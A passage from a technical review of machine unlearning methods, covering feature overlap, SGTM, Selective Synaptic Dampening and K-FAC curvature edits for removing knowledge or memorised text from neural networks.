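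The VES can also overstate the overlap between two subjects. If biology texts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and texts on another subject lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both means are (0, 0) and the score is infinite. But deleting the first coordinate would remove biology and leave the other subject intact. The other two measures would detect a difference, because they compare more than means. All three use one averaged vector per text, so they can miss features active at only a few tokens.

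Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, separated representations in an already trained model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a set of questions about invented authors. For five passes through the data, they pulled the representations of each question to be forgotten towards those of its paraphrases and pushed them away from those of the retained questions. During this stage they also trained on the retained answers, but did nothing to raise the loss on the answers to be forgotten. They then ran ten passes of ordinary unlearning and compared the result with fifteen passes of ordinary unlearning alone. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with retained performance, separation raised the result from 0.734 to 0.771 for one unlearning method and from 0.654 to 0.704 for another.

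This comparison controls for the amount of training, but the first stage already caused some forgetting. A measure of how easily the model reproduces the answers to be forgotten fell from 0.890 to 0.434 before the ordinary unlearning began. The later gain may come partly from this earlier forgetting, and the combined score doesn't show how much of the gain reflects less damage.

### Deleting the reserved weights

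Shilov and colleagues used SGTM for its original purpose, on the same kind of Wikipedia model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero and compared the result with models trained without certain articles. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means a normal model could perform equally well with 38% less compute than the full training run.

| Model | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
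|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, reserved weights deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Trained without biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Trained without biology or adjacent articles | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and so saw more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it also reduced general knowledge slightly and knowledge of adjacent subjects considerably.

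The penalty on adjacent subjects could arise without overlapping features, because medicine articles contain biology and a model that knows less biology should predict them less well. The model trained without biology articles had a 7% penalty on adjacent subjects for this reason, although it could still learn biology from the medicine articles. SGTM can also divert some of the biology in medicine articles into the reserved weights, even though nobody labels it as biology.

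Shilov and colleagues measured this diversion in the English and Spanish models. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish ability matched that of a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. In tests with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger models retained less of the unlabelled Spanish after deletion.

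They also tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on a mixture of biology and other text. The SGTM model needed 350 steps to return to the biology loss of a normal model, as many as the model that had never seen biology or adjacent articles. A model treated with RMU needed only 50. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, RMU may therefore have done very little damage to the knowledge meant to be kept partly because it removed the target knowledge less deeply.

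SGTM must be applied during training, so it can't help with a finished model that lacks reserved weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many separate blocks called experts. The method freezes the shared weights, trains only a designated set of experts on hazardous text, and routes general text only to the other experts. A developer can then remove the designated experts.

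### Overlapping entities and image concepts

Other studies leave the model as it is and compare the damage to knowledge that overlaps more with the damage to knowledge that overlaps less. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, did this for entities such as people, companies and medical terms. They took a model's hidden states at the tokens of an entity's name, averaged them over several prompts and whitened them, as Hu and colleagues did with their keys. They counted two entities as superposed if the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors reached 0.9 in any layer.

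They then removed some entities from the model and tested it on others. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over two models, three subject areas and two unlearning methods, the score for entities that overlapped with the removed ones fell by 0.331, compared with only 0.052 when the removed entities were a random selection of the same size. The score for unrelated entities fell by 0.082 in the first case and 0.027 in the second.

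The damage was much greater where the overlap was high. Li, Zhu and colleagues point out that they matched the number of removed entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so stronger forgetting could explain part of the difference. The overlap may also come from shared features rather than superposition, as with the keys that Hu and colleagues measured.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, found a similar pattern in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They recorded the model's activations for prompts about a concept, such as dogs, and about neighbouring concepts, such as puppies. Their overlap score is the share of the concept's activations that lie close to at least one activation of a neighbour. Two activations count as close if they are within the median distance between the concept's own activations.

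The table shows the results of removing each concept with STEREO, the most aggressive of the thirteen methods tested. The last column shows how reliably the model could still draw the neighbours, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

| Removed concept | Overlap score | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
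| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

Preservation falls as overlap rises, as expected, but very unevenly. Between castle and cat, overlap almost triples and preservation hardly changes, while between cat and dog, overlap rises slightly and preservation collapses. Across five further concepts with overlap scores from 0.37 to 0.83, preservation averaged over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. The scores also depend on when in the image-generation process Wang and colleagues measure them. Castle scores 0.27 halfway through but 0.77 at an earlier step, although the ranking of concepts is more stable.

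None of the thirteen methods both removed more than 90% of the direct depictions of a concept and kept neighbour preservation above 80, on average over the five concepts in the table. Wang and colleagues argue that no method could avoid this trade-off completely. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the removed concept, and let L limit how quickly that probability can change as activations move. Reducing the probability from 1 to ε requires moving the concept's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the same region, their activations must move by an average of at least

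κ(1 − ε)/L.

Unlike the limits on projections, this argument also covers nonlinear edits. But Wang and colleagues define κ as the share of the removed concept's region that other concepts cover, and the proof needs a further assumption to connect this to the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the region. If the removed concept is horses, donkeys and ponies might cover most of its region while nearly all other prompts stay far away. The result also sets a minimum on how far activations move, and moving them doesn't always spoil an image.

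### Damage close to the forget set

Gradient ascent produces this pattern even in linear regression, as Dolgova and Stich (2026) show in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. A linear model with weights θ predicts xᵀθ for an input x. Suppose its error on the example to be forgotten, x_f, is r. One step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the weights by 2ηr·x_f, so the prediction for another example x_q changes by

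2ηr⟨x_q, x_f⟩.

The prediction for an example perpendicular to x_f doesn't change. Under the paper's assumptions about the data, the expected extra squared error on x_q, compared with a model retrained without x_f, is approximately proportional to ⟨x_q, x_f⟩², so halving the overlap reduces the damage to about a quarter. The damage from orthogonal projection depends on squared overlap in the same way. Here, though, the examples overlap because they are similar. There are more examples than dimensions, as is usual in regression, but the model doesn't need to pack extra features into its space.

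Dolgova and Stich then tried to remove the effect of half of the couch images from an image classifier with 100 classes. The model should still have recognised other couches. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points across all retained images, but by 33.1 points on the retained couch images.

Most of this damage was avoidable. Dolgova and Stich trained a small second model on the retained images closest to the forgotten ones and used its predictions as targets for the forgotten images. With these targets, accuracy on retained couches was only 2.2 points below that of the retrained model. Both methods started from the same classifier with the same overlaps, so the choice of method largely determined how severe the damage was. The new targets suit the removal of particular examples, but they would not make the model stop recognising couches, because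 they approximate the predictions of a model that still recognises them.

The effects of unlearning are similarly concentrated in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning changed a model's answers more on retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set. It proposes training more often on these nearby examples. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, instead add a second phase of unlearning that protects closely related examples.

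In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the damage across a wider range of subjects. They started from the topics of the WMDP biology questions, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from them and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all the methods the loss shrank with distance. But accuracy fell much less on even the closest topics than on the WMDP questions themselves, so the methods may have suppressed answers to particular questions more than the knowledge behind them.

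The distances came from a separate text model, so they measure similarity of meaning, not overlap inside Llama. The pattern depended mainly on the unlearning method. Rinberg and colleagues tested two of the methods on other base models, and each method's curves were almost identical across models. Either these models arrange biology in much the same way, or the details matter less than how a method changes the weights.

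Whether more entangled facts are easier or harder to remove can depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact in the forget set was connected to the others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily. After a form of gradient ascent, those facts were less likely to survive than others, with average correlations between connectedness and survival of −0.14 to −0.25. After a method that trains the model to give different answers, they were still more likely to survive, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33.

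## Selecting single weights by curvature

Most importance scores for parameter-level removal estimate curvature, which is how fast the loss rises when a weight moves away from its trained value.

### The Hessian and the Fisher information

Suppose training has ended at a minimum of the loss L, and an editor then changes the weights θ by a small amount Δ. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the loss rises by about

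½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. If only weight i changes, the loss rises by ½HᵢᵢΔᵢ², so the diagonal of H gives one importance score per weight. The other entries matter when several weights change together, because they determine whether the combined rise is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate rises.

Second derivatives are expensive to compute in a large network, but the Fisher information needs only first derivatives. If the model gives an answer y to an input x with probability p(y|x), and g is the gradient of log p(y|x), the Fisher information F is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. For any single answer,

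−∂² log p = ggᵀ − (∂²p)/p.

The left side is the Hessian of the loss on that answer. When we average over the model's predictions, the last term becomes the second derivative of the total probability. That total is always 1, so the term is zero. The Fisher information therefore equals the Hessian if real answers occur as often as the model predicts, and approximates it if the predictions are nearly right.

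Most unlearning methods take the answers from the dataset instead of sampling them from the model, which gives the empirical Fisher information. This can differ a lot from the Hessian. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is 99% confident. The curvature of its loss with respect to its output (before conversion to a probability) is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, whichever answer is correct. The squared gradient is 0.0001 when the classifier is right and 0.98 when it is wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the squared gradient averages 0.0099, which matches the curvature. But on training data that it has learned to classify perfectly, the average is 0.0001, about a hundred times too low.

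The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. *SUV* (2025), which presents a method for removing copyrighted text from language models, gives the memory this would require as the reason for using an approximation. The usual approximation keeps only the diagonal.

In a layer that computes z = Wx, the gradient for the weight from input k to output j is δⱼxₖ, where δⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output j. The diagonal entry for this weight is therefore

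the mean of δⱼ² × xₖ².

A weight scores highly if its input tends to be strong on the examples where its output affects the loss. For two weights that lead from inputs k and l to the same output, the off-diagonal entry is the mean of δⱼ²xₖxₗ, which depends on whether the two inputs are active together and whether their signs match. A feature is a pattern across several inputs, so a method that keeps only the diagonal discards the information that would identify the feature's direction. K-FAC, an approximation of the Fisher information, retains much of this information and is still practical to compute.

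### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, built an unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. They assume that some weights matter to the forget set but not to the retain set, citing earlier findings that networks memorise individual training examples and that weights in later layers are highly specialised. They acknowledge that the two sets share many important weights, so zeroing every weight that matters to the forget set would ruin the model.

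SSD has four steps:

1. Compute the diagonal Fisher score of every weight on all the training data. A developer has to do this only once and can then discard the data.
2. Compute the same scores on the forget set.
3. Select a weight if its forget score is more than α times its score on all data.
4. Multiply each selected weight by λ × (score on all data) / (forget score), or leave it unchanged if this factor exceeds 1.

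In most of their experiments, Foster and colleagues set α to 10 and λ to 1. A weight whose forget score is 20 times its overall score then shrinks to 5% of its original value. Every selected weight loses more than 90% of its value, so the last step nearly sets them all to zero.

The training data include the forget set, which limits how large the ratio can get. If the forget set makes up a share q of the data, the overall score is q times the forget score plus (1 − q) times the retain score, so the ratio can't exceed 1/q, even for a weight that the retain set doesn't use at all. With α = 10, SSD as defined can't select any weight if the forget set makes up a tenth or more of the data. Foster and colleagues use all the data for speed, and argue that the forget set is normally too small for this to matter.

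A weight can also appear specialised just because the model is less sure about the forget set. Suppose the yes-or-no classifier is always right, but with 90% confidence on a small forget set and 99% on everything else. For a weight with equally strong inputs on both, the empirical Fisher scores differ by a factor of 100, so SSD selects it. The true curvatures differ by a factor of only 9, which is below the threshold.

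### Results on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer with 85 million weights. The table shows ResNet-18 results for removing rockets from two models. The first distinguishes the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, one of which is rocket. The second was trained on CIFAR-20, which groups the same images into 20 broader classes, so rockets count as vehicles. The attack uses the model's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training data.

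| | Original | Retrained without rockets | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rocket as its own class** | | | |
| Accuracy on other images | 76.3% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy on rockets | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rockets the attack identifies as training data | 93.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| **Rocket as a kind of vehicle** | | | |
| Accuracy on other images | 82.5% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy on rockets | 79.3% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
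| Rockets the attack identifies as training data | 89.4% | 3.9% | 10.8% |

In the first case, SSD, which involves no retraining, changed only 1.7% of the weights and took two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining. An earlier method based on the Fisher information, which adds noise to every weight according to its importance, reduced accuracy on the other classes to 1.2%.

As with MMLU, the average could hide damage to similar classes, because losing about two of the other 99 classes entirely would also lower it by 1.7 points. To remove one person from a face classifier, Foster and colleagues raised α to 50 because the classes are much more alike, and accuracy on the other faces hardly changed.

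### Sensitivity to settings and random seeds

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, found that the choice of α was critical. SSD damages the model if α is too low and forgets too little if it is too high. Values from about 10 to 80 worked when rocket was its own class, but only about 5 to 25 worked when the same images were treated as a kind of vehicle. λ made little difference unless it was zero, which lowered accuracy sharply.

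They therefore proposed an adaptive version that sets α automatically. It ranks the weights by the ratio of their two scores and selects a top percentage of

log(1 + 100q).

With natural logarithms, the method changes about 0.7% of the weights to remove 1% of the data, and about 2.4% to remove 10%. Schoepf and colleagues made the percentage grow more slowly than the forget set because they expect similar examples to share weights. Setting the percentage from the size of the forget set avoids a search for α, but the method then always selects some weights, even if none is specialised.

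SSD's results also depend on which trained model it starts from. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 from 75 random starting points on each dataset and applied SSD to every resulting model. When they removed a whole class, accuracy on the other classes typically varied by about 11 percentage points between models. It varied by only 0.2 points with a method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set. They estimate that measuring SSD's average retained accuracy to an interval two points wide would take nearly 500 trained models, although the number differs greatly between classes. The common practice of testing a single trained model may therefore give unrepresentative results.

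Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in the original SSD code. The Fisher score is the average of squared gradients, but the code averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them. This can greatly inflate the ratio. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 on every forget example, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability on other data. Both correct scores are 1. With batches of 64 examples, the forget score is still 1, but in the other batches the positive and negative gradients largely cancel, and the average score falls to 1/64. The ratio rises from 1 to 64, so SSD selects a weight that matters equally to both sets.

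When Lanyon and colleagues corrected the error but kept α at 10, accuracy on the removed class varied by about 21 points between models, compared with 0.3 before. Lower ratios may mean that SSD now selects too few weights in some models. This suggests that the original setting compensated for the error, and that the early results are weak evidence for SSD's assumption about specialised weights. It doesn't show that the corrected method is worse, because Lanyon and colleagues didn't search for a better α.

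### A wrong basis and a true overlap

Even with exact scores and a perfectly tuned α, SSD can fail in two ways. The model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with half the squared error as its loss, can show both. Its Hessian and Fisher information (for an output with noise of variance 1) both equal the mean of xxᵀ, so the diagonal score of each weight is the mean square of its input.

In the first case, the two features lie along the perpendicular directions of the rotated layer described earlier, with the feature to forget along (1, 1)/√2 and the feature to keep along (1, −1)/√2. Each example contains one feature at strength 1, so both inputs are 0.71 or −0.71, and each weight scores 0.5 on both the forget set and the retain set. With α at 1 or more, SSD selects neither weight. With a lower α, it selects both and treats them alike.

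The full matrices are

F_forget = ½ [1, 1; 1, 1] and F_retain = ½ [1, −1; −1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. They differ only off the diagonal, but this is enough to separate the features exactly. For a change of length one in the direction u, the curvature is uᵀFu. Along (1, 1)/√2, it is 1 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set, so an editor can change the weights in this direction without any effect on the feature to keep.

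SSD would fail here even with better scores, because it can only shrink weights. Suppose the output has a reading of 1 for each feature, which requires the weights (1.41, 0). Deleting the first feature's contribution changes the weights to (0.71, −0.71), which moves the second weight away from zero. SSD can only shrink the first weight, which lowers both readings by the same proportion.

In the second case, the features are the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier section. The feature to forget lies along (1, 0), and the two to keep lie along (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The matrices are now

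F_forget = [1, 0; 0, 0] and F_retain = [0.25, 0; 0, 0.75].

Both matrices are diagonal, so using only their diagonals loses no information. The first weight scores 1 on the forget set and 0.25 on the retain set. If forget examples are rare, its score on all data is also about 0.25, and SSD selects it for any α below 4. But this weight accounts for a quarter of the total curvature on the retain set. With λ = 1, SSD shrinks it to a quarter of its size. For an output whose weights point in the second feature's direction, this lowers the response to that feature from 1 to 0.81 and leaves the response to the forgotten feature at −0.125 instead of zero.

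To tell the two cases apart, we can compare the curvature on the two sets in every direction:

R(u) = uᵀF_forget u / uᵀF_retain u.

| | Forget scores of the two weights | Retain scores of the two weights | Highest R for a single weight | Highest R for any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular features | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Three features in a plane | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 4 | 4 |

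The problem with the perpendicular features is the choice of basis. No single weight separates the two sets, but a direction in weight space does, so changing the basis solves the problem. It can't solve the problem with the three features, which truly overlap, because every direction that affects the forgotten feature also affects at least one of the others.

An edit can change the response to one feature without affecting another that overlaps it. If the feature to forget lies along (1, 0) and the only feature to keep lies along (0.5, 0.87), their overlap is 0.5. Changing the weights along (0.87, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the second feature, changes the response to the first without affecting the second. This becomes impossible when no direction is perpendicular to all the features to keep, as with the two retained features in the triangle.

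An empirical Fisher matrix computed from N examples has nonzero curvature in at most N independent directions. A language model has billions of weights, so any practical retain set leaves a vast number of directions with zero measured curvature. Changing the weights along some of these directions may still affect the model's output on text that the retain set doesn't cover.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) argues that keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix causes little error in Llama 3.1 8B, because the entries between weights in different layers are mostly small. This argument doesn't cover entries between weights in the same layer. In the example with perpendicular features, both weights are in the same layer, and the entry between them contains all the information that separates the features.

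### Fisher scores in language models

Researchers still use SSD as a baseline. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies it with α = 10 and λ = 1, the values Foster and colleagues used for ResNet-18. Most newer methods for language models use Fisher scores to guide further training instead of shrinking the selected weights once.

FILA computes the ratio of forget score to retain score for every weight. It then trains a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. FILA uses the ratios to initialize the adapter from the parts of the weight matrix that seem most specific to the forget set. VILA is a variant that corrects FILA's estimate of the Fisher information.

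Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, argue that superposition makes such scores unreliable because one weight helps represent many concepts. Their alternative, RILA, initializes the adapter in directions where the layer's outputs vary strongly on forget text and weakly on retain text. It calculates these directions from full covariance matrices, which include the kind of information that the diagonal leaves out.

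They compared the methods on Zephyr-7B, which initially averaged 54.6% accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. The table shows this average after unlearning, so lower is better. Every model kept at least 95% of its original MMLU accuracy. The method in the first row combines gradient ascent on forget text with training on retain text. The method in the second row uses a loss that lowers the probability of the correct token relative to the most likely alternative.

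| Unlearning loss | Ordinary start | FILA | VILA | RILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 47.7% | 50.2% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Lowering the correct token | 47.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 44.0% |

FILA did slightly worse than an ordinary start in both rows. VILA did best in the first row and worst in the second. RILA improved on the ordinary start in both rows, but in the first it was no better than VILA, which relies on single-weight scores. Xiao and colleagues' full method did better than all of these, averaging 35.1% and 41.4%. However, it also adds a training penalty that keeps the adapter's output away from the main directions of the retain text, so its results don't isolate the effect of replacing the weight scores.

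The comparison doesn't test superposition directly either. We would also expect directions to work better than single weights if single weights were the wrong basis but there was no true overlap. FILA did better on a different task, removing facts about invented authors, where it improved the average result for both losses in both models tested. Models learn these facts in a short extra round of training, which may leave a more specific trace in the weights than the original training does, though the experiment doesn't show this.

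In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested twelve methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including one that combines FILA with the token-lowering loss. This combination reduced WMDP accuracy by 59% relative to the original model, to chance level. But accuracy on the nearby MMLU subjects of virology, college biology and computer security also fell by 59%, and the model became far worse at predicting general text. RMU reduced WMDP accuracy by 48% and accuracy on the nearby subjects by 28%. FILA's scores evidently didn't protect related knowledge here, but they may not have caused the damage, because several methods without Fisher scores failed in the same way.

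Ataee and Triantafillou also used diagonal Fisher scores to measure the effects of unlearning. For each method, they calculated how much the scores changed on forget text and on text from the same field that the model should retain. The difference between these changes was essentially unrelated to the difference in accuracy (a correlation of −0.13 across the twelve methods). One method changed the scores more than twice as much on the related text as on the forget text, yet accuracy on related subjects fell by only 7%. Such changes might reflect damage that the accuracy questions miss, or they might be a poor guide to lost knowledge. The scores and accuracy agreed better on general text, where the most destructive methods caused large changes in both.

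Other methods use the scores less strictly or select larger units. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) scales the unlearning change to each weight according to its gradients or diagonal Fisher score, to reduce damage to the retain set. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) selects whole neurons by how strongly their activations affect the forget-set loss. It restricts part of a curvature-based unlearning method to these neurons but still lets the method change the attention layers.

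On questions about invented authors, this restriction raised the share of answers Llama 2 7B was meant to retain and reproduced exactly from 72% to 78%. It also raised the share for answers the model was meant to forget from 10% to 20%, so some of the benefit came from forgetting less. On a second benchmark, the same model both forgot more and retained more with the restriction. Agarwal and colleagues found smaller gains in OLMo-1B, which they attribute to its knowledge of the forget set being spread over more neurons.

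### Specialised weights in later layers

The assumption behind SSD is most plausible for the last layer of an image classifier, which has a separate output for each class. For a weight that leads to the rocket output, δⱼ is substantial on rocket images unless the model is already certain, and close to zero on most other images. Such weights should score much higher on rocket images, and shrinking them doesn't change the outputs for other classes.

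This could explain why α had a wider workable range when rocket was its own class, though the two models also differ in other ways. In the other model, rockets share an output with the rest of the vehicles, so no weights in the last layer are used only for them. The last layer can't account for all of SSD's edit. Only 512 weights lead to the rocket output in ResNet-18, while 1.7% of its 11 million weights is about 190,000.

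Shrinking weights of this kind also suppresses knowledge rather than fully removing it. The model stops naming rockets, but its earlier layers can still represent them. A language model has no output for biology, because its last layer has one output per token, and a token such as "cell" is as useful for writing about prisons and batteries as it is for biology.

Specialised weights may still exist elsewhere, particularly for memorised examples. A network that memorises an unusual image could use a few weights that matter for hardly any other image. But in the toy models discussed earlier, rarer features overlap more, which suggests that they are less likely to have specialised weights. If language models behave similarly, specialised weights would be more likely for a memorised passage than for a rare but general ability.

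The gradients in later layers also give mixed support. *AIM* (2026) measured them in the image-processing part of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. In later layers, gradients from different forget examples became more alike, as did gradients from different retain examples, which fits the idea that these layers are more specialised. But the forget and retain gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, which can only happen if both sets depend on some of the same weights. The diagonal Fisher score can't detect this conflict because it squares the gradients, so even exactly opposite gradients would give every weight the same score on both sets.

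In *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) propose editing the weights where the curvature of the loss on all the training data is lowest. They start from an approximation to retraining that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian and therefore moves weights furthest where the loss is flattest. In the abstract they recommend the highest curvature instead, but the derivation and the main result support the lowest. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they corrected the effect of wrong training labels by editing one of four layers at a time. Editing the third layer, which had the lowest average curvature, improved accuracy more than editing the last.

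An editor can also measure overlap in each layer to choose which layer to edit. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly a language model's activations on forget text and retain text depend on each other, and edits the layer where this dependence is weakest. Within that layer, it trains the model to move its activations on forget text away from their main directions, so it doesn't need to find individual weights that belong only to the forget set.

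## Removing directions in weight space instead of single weights

In the rotated layer, a direction in weight space separates the two features, though no single weight does. Finding such directions in a language model requires the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, but the full matrix is far too large to store. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) approximated the matrix with K-FAC and removed directions from the weights of a trained model.

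### The K-FAC edit

For a layer with inputs x and output gradients δ, the Fisher entry for two weights is the mean of δⱼδₘxₖxₗ. K-FAC replaces this with the mean of δⱼδₘ times the mean of xₖxₗ, on the assumption that inputs and gradients are independent. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this reduces the numbers to store from 281 trillion to 34 million.

The edit has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record x and δ for each weight matrix. The answers used to compute δ come from the model's own predictions, so this estimates the true Fisher information, not the empirical version.
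2. Average xxᵀ to get the matrix A, and δδᵀ to get the matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both. The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue μⱼ is the mean squared strength of the inputs along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of G describe the gradients in the same way.
4. Rewrite the weights as W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each term reads the input along vⱼ and writes to the output along uᵢ, and the estimated curvature for changing its coefficient is λᵢμⱼ.
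5. Sort the pairs by λᵢμⱼ. Keep the highest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set all other coefficients to zero.

The earlier one-output model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the benefit of the rotation. Suppose the feature to forget appears in 1% of examples. If the two features are perpendicular, A has eigenvectors exactly along them, with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.99. Removing the direction with the smaller eigenvalue deletes the rare feature and leaves the common one untouched, which SSD couldn't do with any setting.

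For the three features in a plane, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues of about 0.26 and 0.74. An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature drops (1, 0). This deletes the rare feature, but it is the same orthogonal projection as before, so each of the other two features loses a quarter of its squared length.

The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular, so there are only as many of them as the layer has inputs. The K-FAC basis can therefore correct a wrong basis, but it can't provide a separate direction for each feature in superposition. It also relies on some features being more common or stronger than others. If two perpendicular features are equally common and equally strong, every direction in their plane has the same eigenvalue, so A can't be used to tell the two features apart.

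### Sharp one at a time, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues remove memorised text by deleting the directions in weight space with the lowest curvature. This seems odd because earlier research found that memorised examples have high curvature. If a model has learned a passage word for word, a small change to the relevant weights is enough to spoil its recitation.

Directions that store memorised passages can look flat because their curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others. A direction for some rule of grammar has a curvature of 1 on all of them. Each passage's direction is 100 times as sharp as the grammar direction on that passage, but its average curvature over all 1,000 is only 0.1, a tenth of the grammar direction's.

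Averaging Fisher curvature over different examples dilutes each example's sharp directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but strictly they can't, because Fisher curvature is never negative.

SSD would select the same directions in this example if it could score directions instead of single weights. With one passage as the forget set, the passage's direction scores 100 on the forget set and 0.1 overall, a ratio of 1,000, while the grammar direction has a ratio of 1. The K-FAC edit has no forget set and uses only the overall average, so it can't separate a memorised passage from anything else the model rarely uses.

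Measurements in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data, fit this account. At one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

### Reciting less text

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. They collected 1,000 training-data passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They used half to train BalancedSubnet and choose settings for the K-FAC edit, and the other half for validation. They also tested 512 famous quotations they had not used for either method, asking the model for the last eight tokens of each.

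The K-FAC edit changed two matrices in each of three late layers and kept 60% of the curvature. The table also includes a simpler edit based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which ignores curvature and drops the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC edit | SVD edit |
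|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 23.59 | 22.84 | 22.49 |

The two methods perform similarly on the kind of passage that BalancedSubnet trained on, but very differently on the quotations. This difference gives removing directions an advantage for anyone who wants a model to stop reciting in general. It is weaker evidence that directions are better units than weights, because the methods also have different aims. BalancedSubnet is trained to suppress only a particular set of passages.

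The SVD edit does about as well as the K-FAC edit in this model, so almost any sensible choice of directions may give the benefit. Curvature helped more in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, where the model still recited 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. BalancedSubnet also did less general damage by some measures, with the lowest perplexity of the three in the smaller model and better preservation of the model's ranking of likely next tokens in the larger one.

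An image classifier gave a cleaner test, because the researchers controlled what it had to memorise. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the K-FAC edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these images their false label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit removed as many false labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%).

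### What else the edit removes

In the language model, the directions with low average curvature contained more than recitations.

| Task | Share of the original score kept after the K-FAC edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On a word problem about sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original model's word for word until the final sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics questions but stayed at about 26% on computer science questions.

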